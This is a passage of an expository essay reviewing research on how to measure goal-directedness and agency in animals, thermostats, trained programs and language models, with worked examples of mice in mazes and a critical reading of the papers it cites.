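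The other rows show how much the results depend on the lists. For the triangle that changed balloons, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent model that allows for changes of mind. Without that allowance, the agent explanation needs 133 bits and the triangle is classified as a device. The triangle that follows the walls might be trying to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The random triangle is classified as a device with 92% probability because the device explanation is better than the agent explanation, but both need more than the 200 bits it would take to guess each move blindly.

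Orseau and colleagues acknowledged that the probability is subjective and that every physical system can be described either mechanically or as pursuing a goal. They thought a thermostat was a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally long. They contrasted it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

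Someone who uses the short description, though, must also work out how to win at Go. If the list of devices contains every possible program, some of those programs will include a planner and a goal. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device using a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues considered penalizing programs for their running time to prevent this, but then nearly everything might look like an agent, since the agents' planning would not be penalized. They suggested compensating by penalizing goals more heavily, by an amount the observer chooses.

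### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does just what something that wanted to stop the water would do. The objection may be a little harsh, since "it stays where it is" is also a short description of the rock's behavior. They also pointed out that when a system makes a single choice between left and right, the record is only one bit long, so there is nothing to compress.

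They instead define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock in the pipe fails this test because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe. A falling rock also fails. Suppose a switch on the ground throws the rock back into the air when it lands there. Something that wanted to stay on the ground would have a reason to land elsewhere, but the rock follows the same curve as before. Orseau and colleagues had already concluded by different reasoning that a falling stone isn't an agent, because Newton's laws predict its curve and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve's shape.

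Kenton and colleagues illustrated the test with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, against 30% for choosing left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left becomes the better policy, and a mouse that wants the cheese should switch once it has learned about the change. It should also switch if the ice stays the same and the cheese moves to the left.

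The same method can distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the experimenters start handing out cheese regardless of where the mouse stands. A mouse that cared only about cheese would stop adjusting to the ice, because its position would no longer affect what it gets. If it kept adjusting, it would seem to care about the position for its own sake.

The case of the cat at the mousehole lacked such a test. Suppose the owner moves the cream to the kitchen and the cat, having learned this, stays where it is. Then the mice start coming out behind the stove, and the cat moves there. It was evidently waiting for mice. We can learn this without looking inside the cat's head, and the definition doesn't require a mouse to be in the hole at the time. But if the cat needs several days to learn about each change, the test will show what it generally prefers at that spot, which may not be what it is waiting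 for today. Using a sound the cat already knows, such as scratching, would make the test quicker.

An ordinary thermostat fails the adaptation test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will keep getting colder. Yet the thermostat passes Flint's test of recovery from disturbance, because opening a window changes the state of the room but not the effect of the heater. Rewiring the heater changes what the thermostat's own action does, so the adaptation test is closer to the strong sense of "goal-directed".

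Kenton and colleagues added that if the designers had known about the rewired heater, they would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* is therefore an agent. Kenton and colleagues treated trained programs the same way. A program that has finished learning generally won't adapt when its actions start having different effects, but the training process would have produced a different program if its actions had had those effects during training. They considered it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

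That seems right about thermostats, but it makes the test very easy to pass. A plumber who picked a rock to block a pipe would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together also count as an agent. To judge danger, we usually need to know about the part that remains once the designers are no longer involved. A finished program that can't adapt to a change in its surroundings is less worrying than one that can, even if identical training processes produced both.

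The test also requires that the system can find out about the change. The woman with the button presses it because she has overwhelming false evidence that it creates paintings. If we secretly reverse what the button does, she will keep pressing it, and we learn nothing about whether she likes paintings. Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by letting the mouse learn from repeated trials. When an unfamiliar machine fails to adapt, it may be hard to tell whether it had no goal or had not detected the change.

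"Discovering Agents" (2022) proves that its procedure correctly identifies the agents in a model, along with what they decide and value, assuming that every agent responds optimally to every change. A real mouse that adapts only most of the time doesn't meet that assumption, so the procedure might still identify it as an agent, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How many bits the goal is worth

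Since mice adapt imperfectly, a score would be more useful than a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better we can predict its behavior if we assume it pursues a stated utility function than if we assume it chooses at random.

To get predictions from a utility function, they consider every average utility the system could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each of these levels they take the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. This gives a family of models, *m*, running from hopeless to perfect. The score is

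max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log₂ *m*(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ],

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it then does, *n* is the number of options it had, and the sum covers all its decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm rewards the model for giving a high probability to what the system did, and the second subtracts what blind guessing would have earned.

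Take a maze with one junction. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model in the family also gives 90% to that turn, so the score is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂(1/2) = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

With two options, the measure can be at most 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the 80% case using natural logarithms and got 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69, which is 0.28 bits out of 1.

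| How often the mouse turns towards the cheese | Score for "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, because it turns towards the cheese half the time. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help anyone predict it.

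The bottom rows look odd because a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues explained that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They suggested making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance, but left this out of their own definition for simplicity.

They proved that doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because neither changes what the mouse ought to do. They also proved that the score is never negative, that it is 0 for purely random behaviour or for a goal that concerns only things the system can't affect, and that it reaches its maximum when the system follows a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst.

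The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that runs ten such mazes, choosing correctly 90% of the time, scores 5.3 bits. This is ten times the score for one maze because we have ten times as much evidence, not because the mouse wants cheese ten times as much. MacDermott and colleagues likewise interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

They thought their measure improved on the adaptation test in another way. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning the settings that govern how other things behave. The procedure finds an agent in the maze if the location of the cheese is labeled a mechanism but not if it is labeled an ordinary variable, even though the mouse does the same thing in both cases. The 2024 measure gives the same score under both labels.

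But unlike the adaptation test, this score can't distinguish a goal from a habit that produces the same behavior. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always turns right. The mouse scores 1 bit for wanting the cheese, but it would score the same if it had never noticed the cheese and turned right out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that their score applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured, and suggested that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. In this maze, that would mean moving the cheese to the left and seeing whether the mouse still turns right.

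### Mazes without cheese and holes without exits

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They began with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese as well as possible. They concluded that the definition is too permissive, because under it any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

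The formula doesn't support this. If no path leads to cheese, every policy earns the same utility, so the only model in the family is blind guessing. The score measures the advantage over blind guessing, so it is 0 bits whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal only because the formula assigns none of them any goal-directedness.

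A hungry mouse in an empty maze may be after cheese that isn't there, like the cat at the empty mousehole, but it will still score 0. The measure can therefore miss a real goal, which is the opposite of the problem they describe, where it detects a goal that doesn't exist. MacDermott and colleagues warned that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent, and the remedy is to test the mouse in a maze that has cheese.

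Rajcic and Søgaard next replaced the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They thought the proof about things a system can't affect might or might not cover this case, depending on how we set up the problem. It does depend on that, but this doesn't undermine the measure, because we have to specify a goal before we can calculate a score. If the proposed goal is to end up in the black hole, both turns achieve it equally well and the score is 0. If the goal is to be swallowed as late as possible, and the left-hand path is longer, a mouse that always turns left scores 1 bit.

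Their example with two mice raises a more practical difficulty. Each mouse smells the cheese, sees what the other decides, and moves at the same moment. Rajcic and Søgaard pointed out that each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. The loop comes partly from how they describe the case, because two mice can't each see the other's move before making their own. But even if the mice take turns, the best policy for one depends on the policy of the other. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

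If the other mouse has settled habits, we can treat it as part of the maze. Suppose it always runs left and gets there first. Our mouse can now get the cheese only when the cheese is on the right. If our mouse still heads for the cheese 90% of the time, it scores 0.53 bits on half the runs and nothing on the others, an average of 0.27. The score has halved although our mouse behaves as before. If the other mouse learns from what ours does, the score may soon change again.

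*Discovering Agents* handles rivals better because it allows their policies to depend on each other in a circle. But when a human and a robot who were partners shared a utility function, the procedure assigned all their decisions to one agent. It would presumably do the same with two mice that share whatever cheese either of them finds. Cases with two mice therefore limit what researchers can compute, and sometimes which mouse they can attribute the goal to, but they don't show that the score for one mouse in one known maze is wrong.

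### Probing for goals inside a network

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticized attempts to detect goal-directedness from a system's internal states. Their main example was *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which defines goal-directedness by comparing two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does well on it. A policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is to come from the second method relative to the first. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate which method had produced a given policy. If the classifier gives the second method a probability of 90%, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

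They tested this on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue to whether a policy was made for a reward was whether it chose actions that left the system in the same state. Policies made for a reward did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

Xu and Rivera then tested Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies further with every word fragment of a mathematical answer counting towards the error, and others with only one or ten randomly chosen fragments counting. They considered the second method similar to a sparse reward, which a system receives in only a few situations and may have to plan for. A classifier using the models' internal numbers could distinguish the groups, even in models trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera called the evidence preliminary and said it is hard to establish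 what the right answer would be.

The classifier may well be detecting something real, but it isn't clear that this is goal-directedness. Scoring a model on one random fragment of an answer gives it less feedback without giving it a more distant goal. To connect the result with goals, someone would have to show that the models trained on sparse feedback behave differently, for example by adapting better when a familiar method stops working.

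Rajcic and Søgaard objected more generally that two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a classifier that has learned to detect the goal of finding cheese in one network may not recognize it in another. They added that a goal need not be wholly inside the system, since a mouse might find cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. To support their objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks and tested whether other classifiers could identify from the networks' weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

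This evidence is weaker than it appears. A network can store the same learning in many arrangements of weights, so goals are hard to detect from raw weights. Xu and Rivera, by contrast, read the activity of copies of a single model, which all started from the same weights. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of a goal. In the Sokoban network, simple probes found the planned routes, and editing those routes changed the network's behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a probe needs checking on each new kind of system, but their experiment doesn't show that goals can't be detected inside a network.

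### How finely to state the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's best objection is about how precisely we specify a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and they ask how a measure could distinguish a system whose goal includes that condition from one whose goal doesn't.

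Well-chosen tests can distinguish some of these goals. In mazes where the cheese is the only yellow thing, if the mouse that is really looking for something yellow goes to the cheese 90% of the time, it scores 0.53 bits for both "get the cheese" and "get something yellow". If half the runs instead have white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other, the score for "get something yellow" stays at 0.53 bits. The score for "get the cheese" drops to 0, because the mouse turns towards the cheese 10% of the time in the runs with the sponge and 90% of the time in the rest.

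When two proposed goals predict the same behavior in every test, the measure tends to favor the narrower one. For example, a mouse is at a junction with four arms, A to D, and there is cheese at the ends of A and B. Arm A is slightly shorter, and the mouse always takes it.

| Proposed goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Reach the end of A | 2 bits |
| Reach cheese, which is in A and B | 1 bit |
| Reach the end of A, B or C | 0.42 bits |
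| Reach the end of any arm | 0 bits |

Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power would give the same figures for a mouse that always succeeds, if all four arms counted equally. Anyone who searches for the goal with the highest score will conclude that the mouse wants to be in arm A, but it may only want cheese and prefer a short walk.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same thing in an experiment. Their program had to cross a grid to a goal area while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As they enlarged the area from one square to four, the score for the program's actual reward went down, because reaching a large area is less impressive. When they instead used whichever utility function fit best, the score stayed high. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behavior better than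 the one it had been optimizing.

They also proved a result that makes the problem worse. If a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. They saw this as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a goal for next week by looking at tomorrow. But it also means that when the two outcomes always occur together, we can't tell from a high score which one the system is pursuing.

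In the maze, we could find out by blocking arm A. A mouse that wants cheese should then take arm B, while one that wants to be in A has no reason to prefer B to the other arms and might scratch at the barrier. With this adaptation test, we can distinguish between any two goals that would lead to different behaviour, but we can't rule out every alternative, because we could still ask whether the mouse would want cheese from another dairy or on a different day.

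The fineness objection defeats the measure as a way of discovering a system's goal, at least when nobody has already narrowed down the possibilities, but not as a way of testing a goal that someone has named. Given the maze, the mouse's habits and the goal "get the cheese", anyone who does the calculation will get 0.53 bits. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a number measures only how well a formal model fits a system, but they also say they do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided. They would rather watch AI agents in realistic simulations and see what patterns appear under different constraints. That would be useful, but whoever designs the simulation still has to decide which constraints to vary, since a simulated mouse will also keep running down arm A if nobody blocks it.

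## Whether dependence on a chosen frame makes goals unreal, 2022 to 2026

To find out what the mouse wants, an experimenter first has to decide which arm of the maze to block. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, argued that any measurement of agency unavoidably depends on choices like this, which the system itself doesn't determine. By *agency* they meant a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal.

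Abel and colleagues started from a definition of an agent drawn largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues. It has four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argued that each condition requires a prior choice, and they called the set of four choices a *reference frame*.

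| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system ends | A person wielding a stick, counted with or without the stick |
| Source of action | Which causes the model includes | A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| Goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing one | A rock whose "goal" is to convince everyone that it is a rock |
| Adaptivity | Which changes in output count | A program that always responds to the same input in the same way |

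The boundary matters for software too. One could draw it around a whole neural network that learns from rewards, or around only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which. The goal also has to be chosen, because many different rewards, including a reward of zero for everything, fit the same behaviour. As for adaptivity, suppose a program steps left when it sees red and right when it sees green. It seems adaptive because its output changes with its input, but by a stricter standard it isn't, because the rule it follows never changes.

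Abel and colleagues described their argument as "purely philosophical". They gave no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof, though they thought the materials for both already exist. They also left open how to choose a frame.

### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Some mathematics already existed for the condition about goals. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) asked when an observer who knows how a machine works can consistently treat it as a rational agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets clues about the state of the world but can't see it directly. The agent's rewards depend on this hidden state and on its actions. The standard solution is to keep a probability for each possible hidden state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every clue, and take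 the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight.

To interpret a machine in this way, the observer assigns a belief to each of its internal states. The interpretation is consistent if updating the old belief on an input by Bayes' rule always gives the belief assigned to the machine's next state, and if the machine's output is always the best action given its current belief. Biehl and Virgo call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

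They adapted an example from a 1978 paper by Sondik. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1 and receives a 1 or a 2 at each step. It outputs 1 if the stored number is below 0.1188, and 2 otherwise. The observer reads the number as the machine's probability that something hidden is in condition A rather than condition B. Suppose the number is 0.5, so that the machine outputs 2. In the decision problem, the hidden thing will then be in A with probability 0.45, and the chance of receiving a 2 is 0.1 in A and 0.6 in B. If a 2 arrives, Bayes' rule gives

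(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12,

which is exactly the number the machine stores next. After another 2 the number falls to about 0.105, and the output switches to 1.

The outputs also have to be optimal, and here the example contains a slip. Biehl and Virgo list the payoffs as rewards, with 4 for output 1 and 0 for output 2 when the hidden thing is in A. But a machine that is certain of A outputs 2, and it can't gain enough later to make up the difference. The slip is easy to correct by reading the figures as costs, as the title of Sondik's paper suggests. The beliefs update properly under either reading, but the outputs are optimal only if the figures are costs, so the test can reject an interpretation.

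Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but the beliefs needn't be correct. The machine's real surroundings may contain nothing like A or B, and even a machine without outputs can be consistently interpreted as believing that it is influencing the world. Their test also differs from Dennett's because their observer already knows the machine's dynamics and, like his Martians, doesn't need better predictions. The test demands exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes anything that reasons only approximately, as people do.

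McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagined a theorist studying something like a robot that somebody else built. The theorist knows how the robot would respond to any sequence of inputs, but not what is inside it. To interpret the robot, the theorist describes an imaginary environment and a rule for when success occurs there. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once, the theorist may treat the robot as believing it is in that environment and wanting to succeed.

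An observer has to attribute beliefs and goals together, because different combinations of them can often explain the same action. Suppose a robot wants at least one success, and further successes are worth nothing to it. Its first move has a 90% chance of succeeding and taking it to room X, and otherwise fails and takes it to room Y. The robot can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing button A would bring a second success in X, and pressing button B would bring a first success in Y. The robot should press B, which raises its chance of at least one success from 90% to 100%. An observer who sees it press B could say that it thinks it is probably in X but is providing for the other case, or that it is certain it is in Y. Both readings fit, and McGregor and colleagues proved that the second kind is always available. If a reading is permissible now, it remains permissible after the next step, provided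 that we update the beliefs in it as though success had not yet occurred.

They also proved that every system has at least one permissible reading, which may be trivial. If the system is deterministic, at least one reading makes its behaviour better than any alternative. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) showed how to construct such a reading. For a robot that twitches left, right, left, right for ever, the imagined environment offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step until the robot breaks the pattern, and no chance afterwards. A robot that breaks it on the first twitch has had one chance, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. One that breaks it on the third twitch has had three, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)³, or 63/64. Only a robot that never breaks the pattern succeeds with probability 1.

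A robot that tosses a coin to decide can't be uniquely best in this way, because its chance of success is an average over the fixed behaviours it mixes, and at least one of these must do as well as the average. Limits on memory can change this. For example, a driver may want to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but be unable to remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never turns, he doesn't leave at all. Tossing a fair coin at every exit gives him a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of taking the second, which is the best he can do.

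Because of the result about deterministic systems, McGregor and colleagues doubted that anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do with their triangle and balloons. The doubt is justified if every permissible reading counts equally. But the environment we built for the twitching robot contains a complete copy of the robot's behaviour, so describing that environment saves no bits, whereas "it is going to the red balloon" saves some. McGregor and colleagues suspected that readings like the one for the twitching robot would rarely be useful. They acknowledged that their framework can't yet rank readings, and thought that limits on memory and computation might provide a way to do so.

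### Relative and arbitrary

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without depending on anyone's opinion. If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is more real than the other, but anyone who measures her speed relative to the ground and gets 25 has made a mistake.

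We can convert a speed from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 30, and some facts, such as whether the passenger bumps into the conductor, are the same in both frames. But nobody has a general rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, and it is hard to see how to write one without a mathematical definition of a frame. Still, the comparison with speed shows that goals *could* be both relative and real, so their being relative does not imply that they are unreal.

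Abel and colleagues called the choices in a frame "arbitrary". This could mean that the system doesn't dictate the choice, or that no choice is better than any other. Their argument supports only the first, weaker claim. For instance, they say that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. To conclude that goals are unreal, we would also have to know that those frames are equally good, which Abel and colleagues treat as an open question. They suggest that some frames might be better because they have more predictive or explanatory power.

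Some of the choices are also less troubling than they look. If one person asks about the man and another about the man with his stick, their questions differ, and both can be right. Abel and colleagues anticipated this reply and said that their case does not rest on the boundary alone. The dispute over adaptivity is mostly about a word, since everyone agrees on what the program does when it sees red. And sometimes a frame leaves out something important. In a model that includes the wall but not the wrecking ball, the wall may appear to cause its own fall, even though stopping the ball would keep it standing.

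### The broken thermostat

Abel and colleagues use a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees to show how one can read a goal into almost anything. If the thermostat is stuck sending one signal to the heater, and on a calm day that signal happens to keep the room at 20, then judged by its output alone, it perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees".

Now someone opens a window and the room cools to 14. A working thermostat would run the heater for longer, but the broken one keeps sending the same signal. In a frame that includes interventions, it does not have the goal of keeping the room at 20, and anybody who opens the window can confirm this. Both frames give the same account of every signal the thermostat has sent, but the second includes more facts, some of which bear directly on whether the thermostat is responsible for the temperature.

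Someone can still claim that the system has a goal by restating the goal as "send this signal", since an open window would not be evidence against that goal. But then, as with Yudkowsky's coin that always lands heads, saying that the system wants something adds nothing.

A more interesting defence is that the thermostat still wants 20 degrees but falsely believes that the room is already at 20. McGregor and colleagues would permit this reading, because the environment a system "believes" in need not be the real one. A person misled by a faulty thermometer turns up the heating once she has a good one, so we can test the thermostat by replacing its sensor. If its signal still doesn't change, the supposed belief explained nothing. If the signal does change, only the sensor was broken, and "false belief" was a fair description of the fault.

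### What could favour one frame over another

Including interventions doesn't determine a unique frame, because we still have to say which interventions count. A working thermostat copes with an open window but fails if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Anyone who counts opening the window but not rewiring the heater has to justify that choice.

One possible reason is that a frame helps us predict. If we want to know where the tip of the stick will go, it is easiest to treat the man and the stick as one system, as we treat an arm and its hand. If we want to know what he will do when the stick snaps, we should treat it as a tool that he may replace. The better boundary depends on the question we ask rather than on our taste. Predictors with different knowledge may still prefer different frames, as the tenant and the heating engineer do.

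Another reason is that we use a frame to learn what we can change. An operator who wants to stop a machine needs to know what the machine will do when someone reaches for the switch. A frame in which the switch can move is better for that purpose than one that treats the switch as fixed, even if both predict an ordinary day's work equally well.

These reasons still appeal to the interests of an observer. Biologists and philosophers in another tradition look for a standard in the system itself. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) start from the living cell, which makes and repairs the enzymes and membranes on which its own continuation depends. They define goal-directedness as a bias towards the possible futures that preserve this self-maintaining organization. This is narrower than the weak sense of the term, because it excludes thermostats, whose targets come from a designer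 or user. They reserve "agency" for a system that also uses an organization it maintains for itself to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures.

They don't claim to have removed the observer. They want investigators to test for this kind of self-production "perspectivally without becoming arbitrary", and propose a procedure with six steps:

1. State the phenomenon, the proposed boundary and the period of interest.
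2. Separate longer-lasting structures, such as a membrane, from the faster processes that they channel.
3. Map which parts produce, repair or regulate which others, and record what comes from outside.
4. Disturb the parts, with controls for general damage, and check that the effects match the map.
5. Interrupt a part and see whether the system restores or replaces it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries, disturbances and timescales.

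The last step is the best practical reply to the argument from frames. If the verdict stays the same under every plausible boundary, it resembles the passenger bumping into the conductor, which happens in both frames. If the verdict changes, the investigator learns which choice it depends on. For example, a virus can't rebuild itself in isolation, but if the boundary includes the infected cell, the virus is part of an organization that can produce more viruses. Both statements are useful, and the second doesn't make the first false.

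López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a score for how far a system maintains its own means of sensing and control. The score is the share of the relevant parts, weighted by how much they matter for survival, that are in working use and that the system produces or maintains itself. If a parasite has three such parts with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and its host supplies the last, the score is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. The weights depend on what the investigator counts as survival, so this score too depends on a choice of frame. They present such scores as a starting point for experiments, and the conditions behind them are so far conceptual.

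It is also unclear whether survival is the cell's own standard. Searle held that we call pumping the heart's function only because we value survival. A defender of the biological view can answer that an organism that fails to maintain itself ceases to exist, whatever we value. But so does a candle flame that runs out of wax. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a flame, unlike a cell, doesn't produce and repair the structures that sustain it. Flames and cells do differ in this way, but we need a further argument to show that the cell *should* repair itself.

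Survival also does not fit every goal. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Stinging goes against the only goal this account gives her if we draw the boundary around the bee, but serves it if we draw the boundary around the colony. The supposedly internal standard therefore depends on the boundary, which Abel and colleagues said somebody has to choose.

The different ways of justifying a frame agree about some systems and disagree about others:

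| System and proposed target | Does assuming the target help us to predict it? | Does it adjust when someone interferes? | Does it make and repair its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken thermostat: room at 20 degrees | No | No | No |
| Working thermostat: room at 20 degrees | Yes, for a tenant | Yes, if someone opens a window | No |
| Guided missile: hitting a ship | Yes | Yes, if the ship turns | No |
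| Bacterium: reaching sugar | Yes | Yes, if someone moves the sugar | Yes |

López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that an artificial system could qualify if it regenerated its own organization, but they say that conventional machines still depend mainly on people for repairs and goals. This may be a good reason to deny that a missile has goals of its own, but it is not a reason to expect it to miss. Its makers supply all of its norms, and it destroys itself when it succeeds, yet a ship's crew can change course to see whether it follows them.

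## Whether language models hold stable targets, 2022 to 2026

A language model's target, if it has one, seems to change with every request, whereas a guided missile has one target. Developers train a language model, which is a large neural network, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. If one person asks it for the best case for buying a certain car and another asks for the best case against, it will supply both. The numbers that make up the network are the same in both conversations, and only the prompt, the text that the user supplies, is different.

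Anyone who asks what a language model is optimizing for therefore has to say whether they mean the network or the network together with a prompt. The question also became much easier to test, because a researcher can spend an afternoon running a language model through the same situation a thousand times and changing one detail, which nobody can do with a cat at a mousehole.

### A rule and its characters

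In a 2022 essay, a writer known as Janus called a network trained to predict text a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock, a thief and a policeman, and we don't attribute the thief's or the policeman's goals to the laws. Janus thought that such a network is likewise a rule for continuing whatever text it gets, and that any goals belong to the characters in the text.

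Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* retells an example from Janus's essay. A user asked GPT, OpenAI's language model, a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. If the model had been doing its best to answer the first time, the new wording shouldn't have helped. On Janus's account, the model was only completing a text that contained a question, and a dumb answer was a plausible continuation.

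This explains well why one network can seem to have a goal in one conversation and the opposite goal in the next. It offers little reassurance, because a character can do real harm if someone lets its text control a bank account. It also describes the models of 2022 better than later ones. Developers now reward many models for results, such as code that passes its tests, and this could favour the same ends whatever the prompt says. Testing this requires comparing one network's choices across many prompts.

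### Kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroids

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, the United States adopting a carbon tax, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

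They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a bell-shaped range of utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0. If both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it gives Φ(0.5), or 69%.

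The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its choices. Preference cycles, which would expose a model to a money pump, also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair.

Mazeika and colleagues took these results to mean that value systems have emerged in language models. But any rule that scores each outcome will produce a ranking without cycles. A program that scored the descriptions by how pleasant their words usually sound would fit a utility function perfectly, yet do nothing to bring about the outcomes described. So the absence of cycles shows that the model ranks the outcomes consistently, but not that it will act on the ranking.

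Other tests came closer to action. In 20 small scenarios, larger models tended to rate a state more highly if it was likely to lead to a good result, as one would expect if they valued it as a means. The fit was much worse when the researchers analysed the same answers using unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They also asked open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is the most relevant of the results, but the models only stated what they would do and didn't have to overcome any obstacles to do it.

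*Utility Engineering* also reports how models trade one good for another. The researchers fitted a utility curve for each quantity *N* of a good, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. If the curves for lives in two countries both have *a* = 1 and their *b*s differ by 2.3, ten lives in one country are worth one life in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers estimated a rate of roughly ten to one between American and Japanese lives for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and regarded it as a deeply ingrained bias.

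### A scale with a middle

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the bias arose partly because the model couldn't say it had no preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using either a four-point scale, which forces a choice, or a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The model favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

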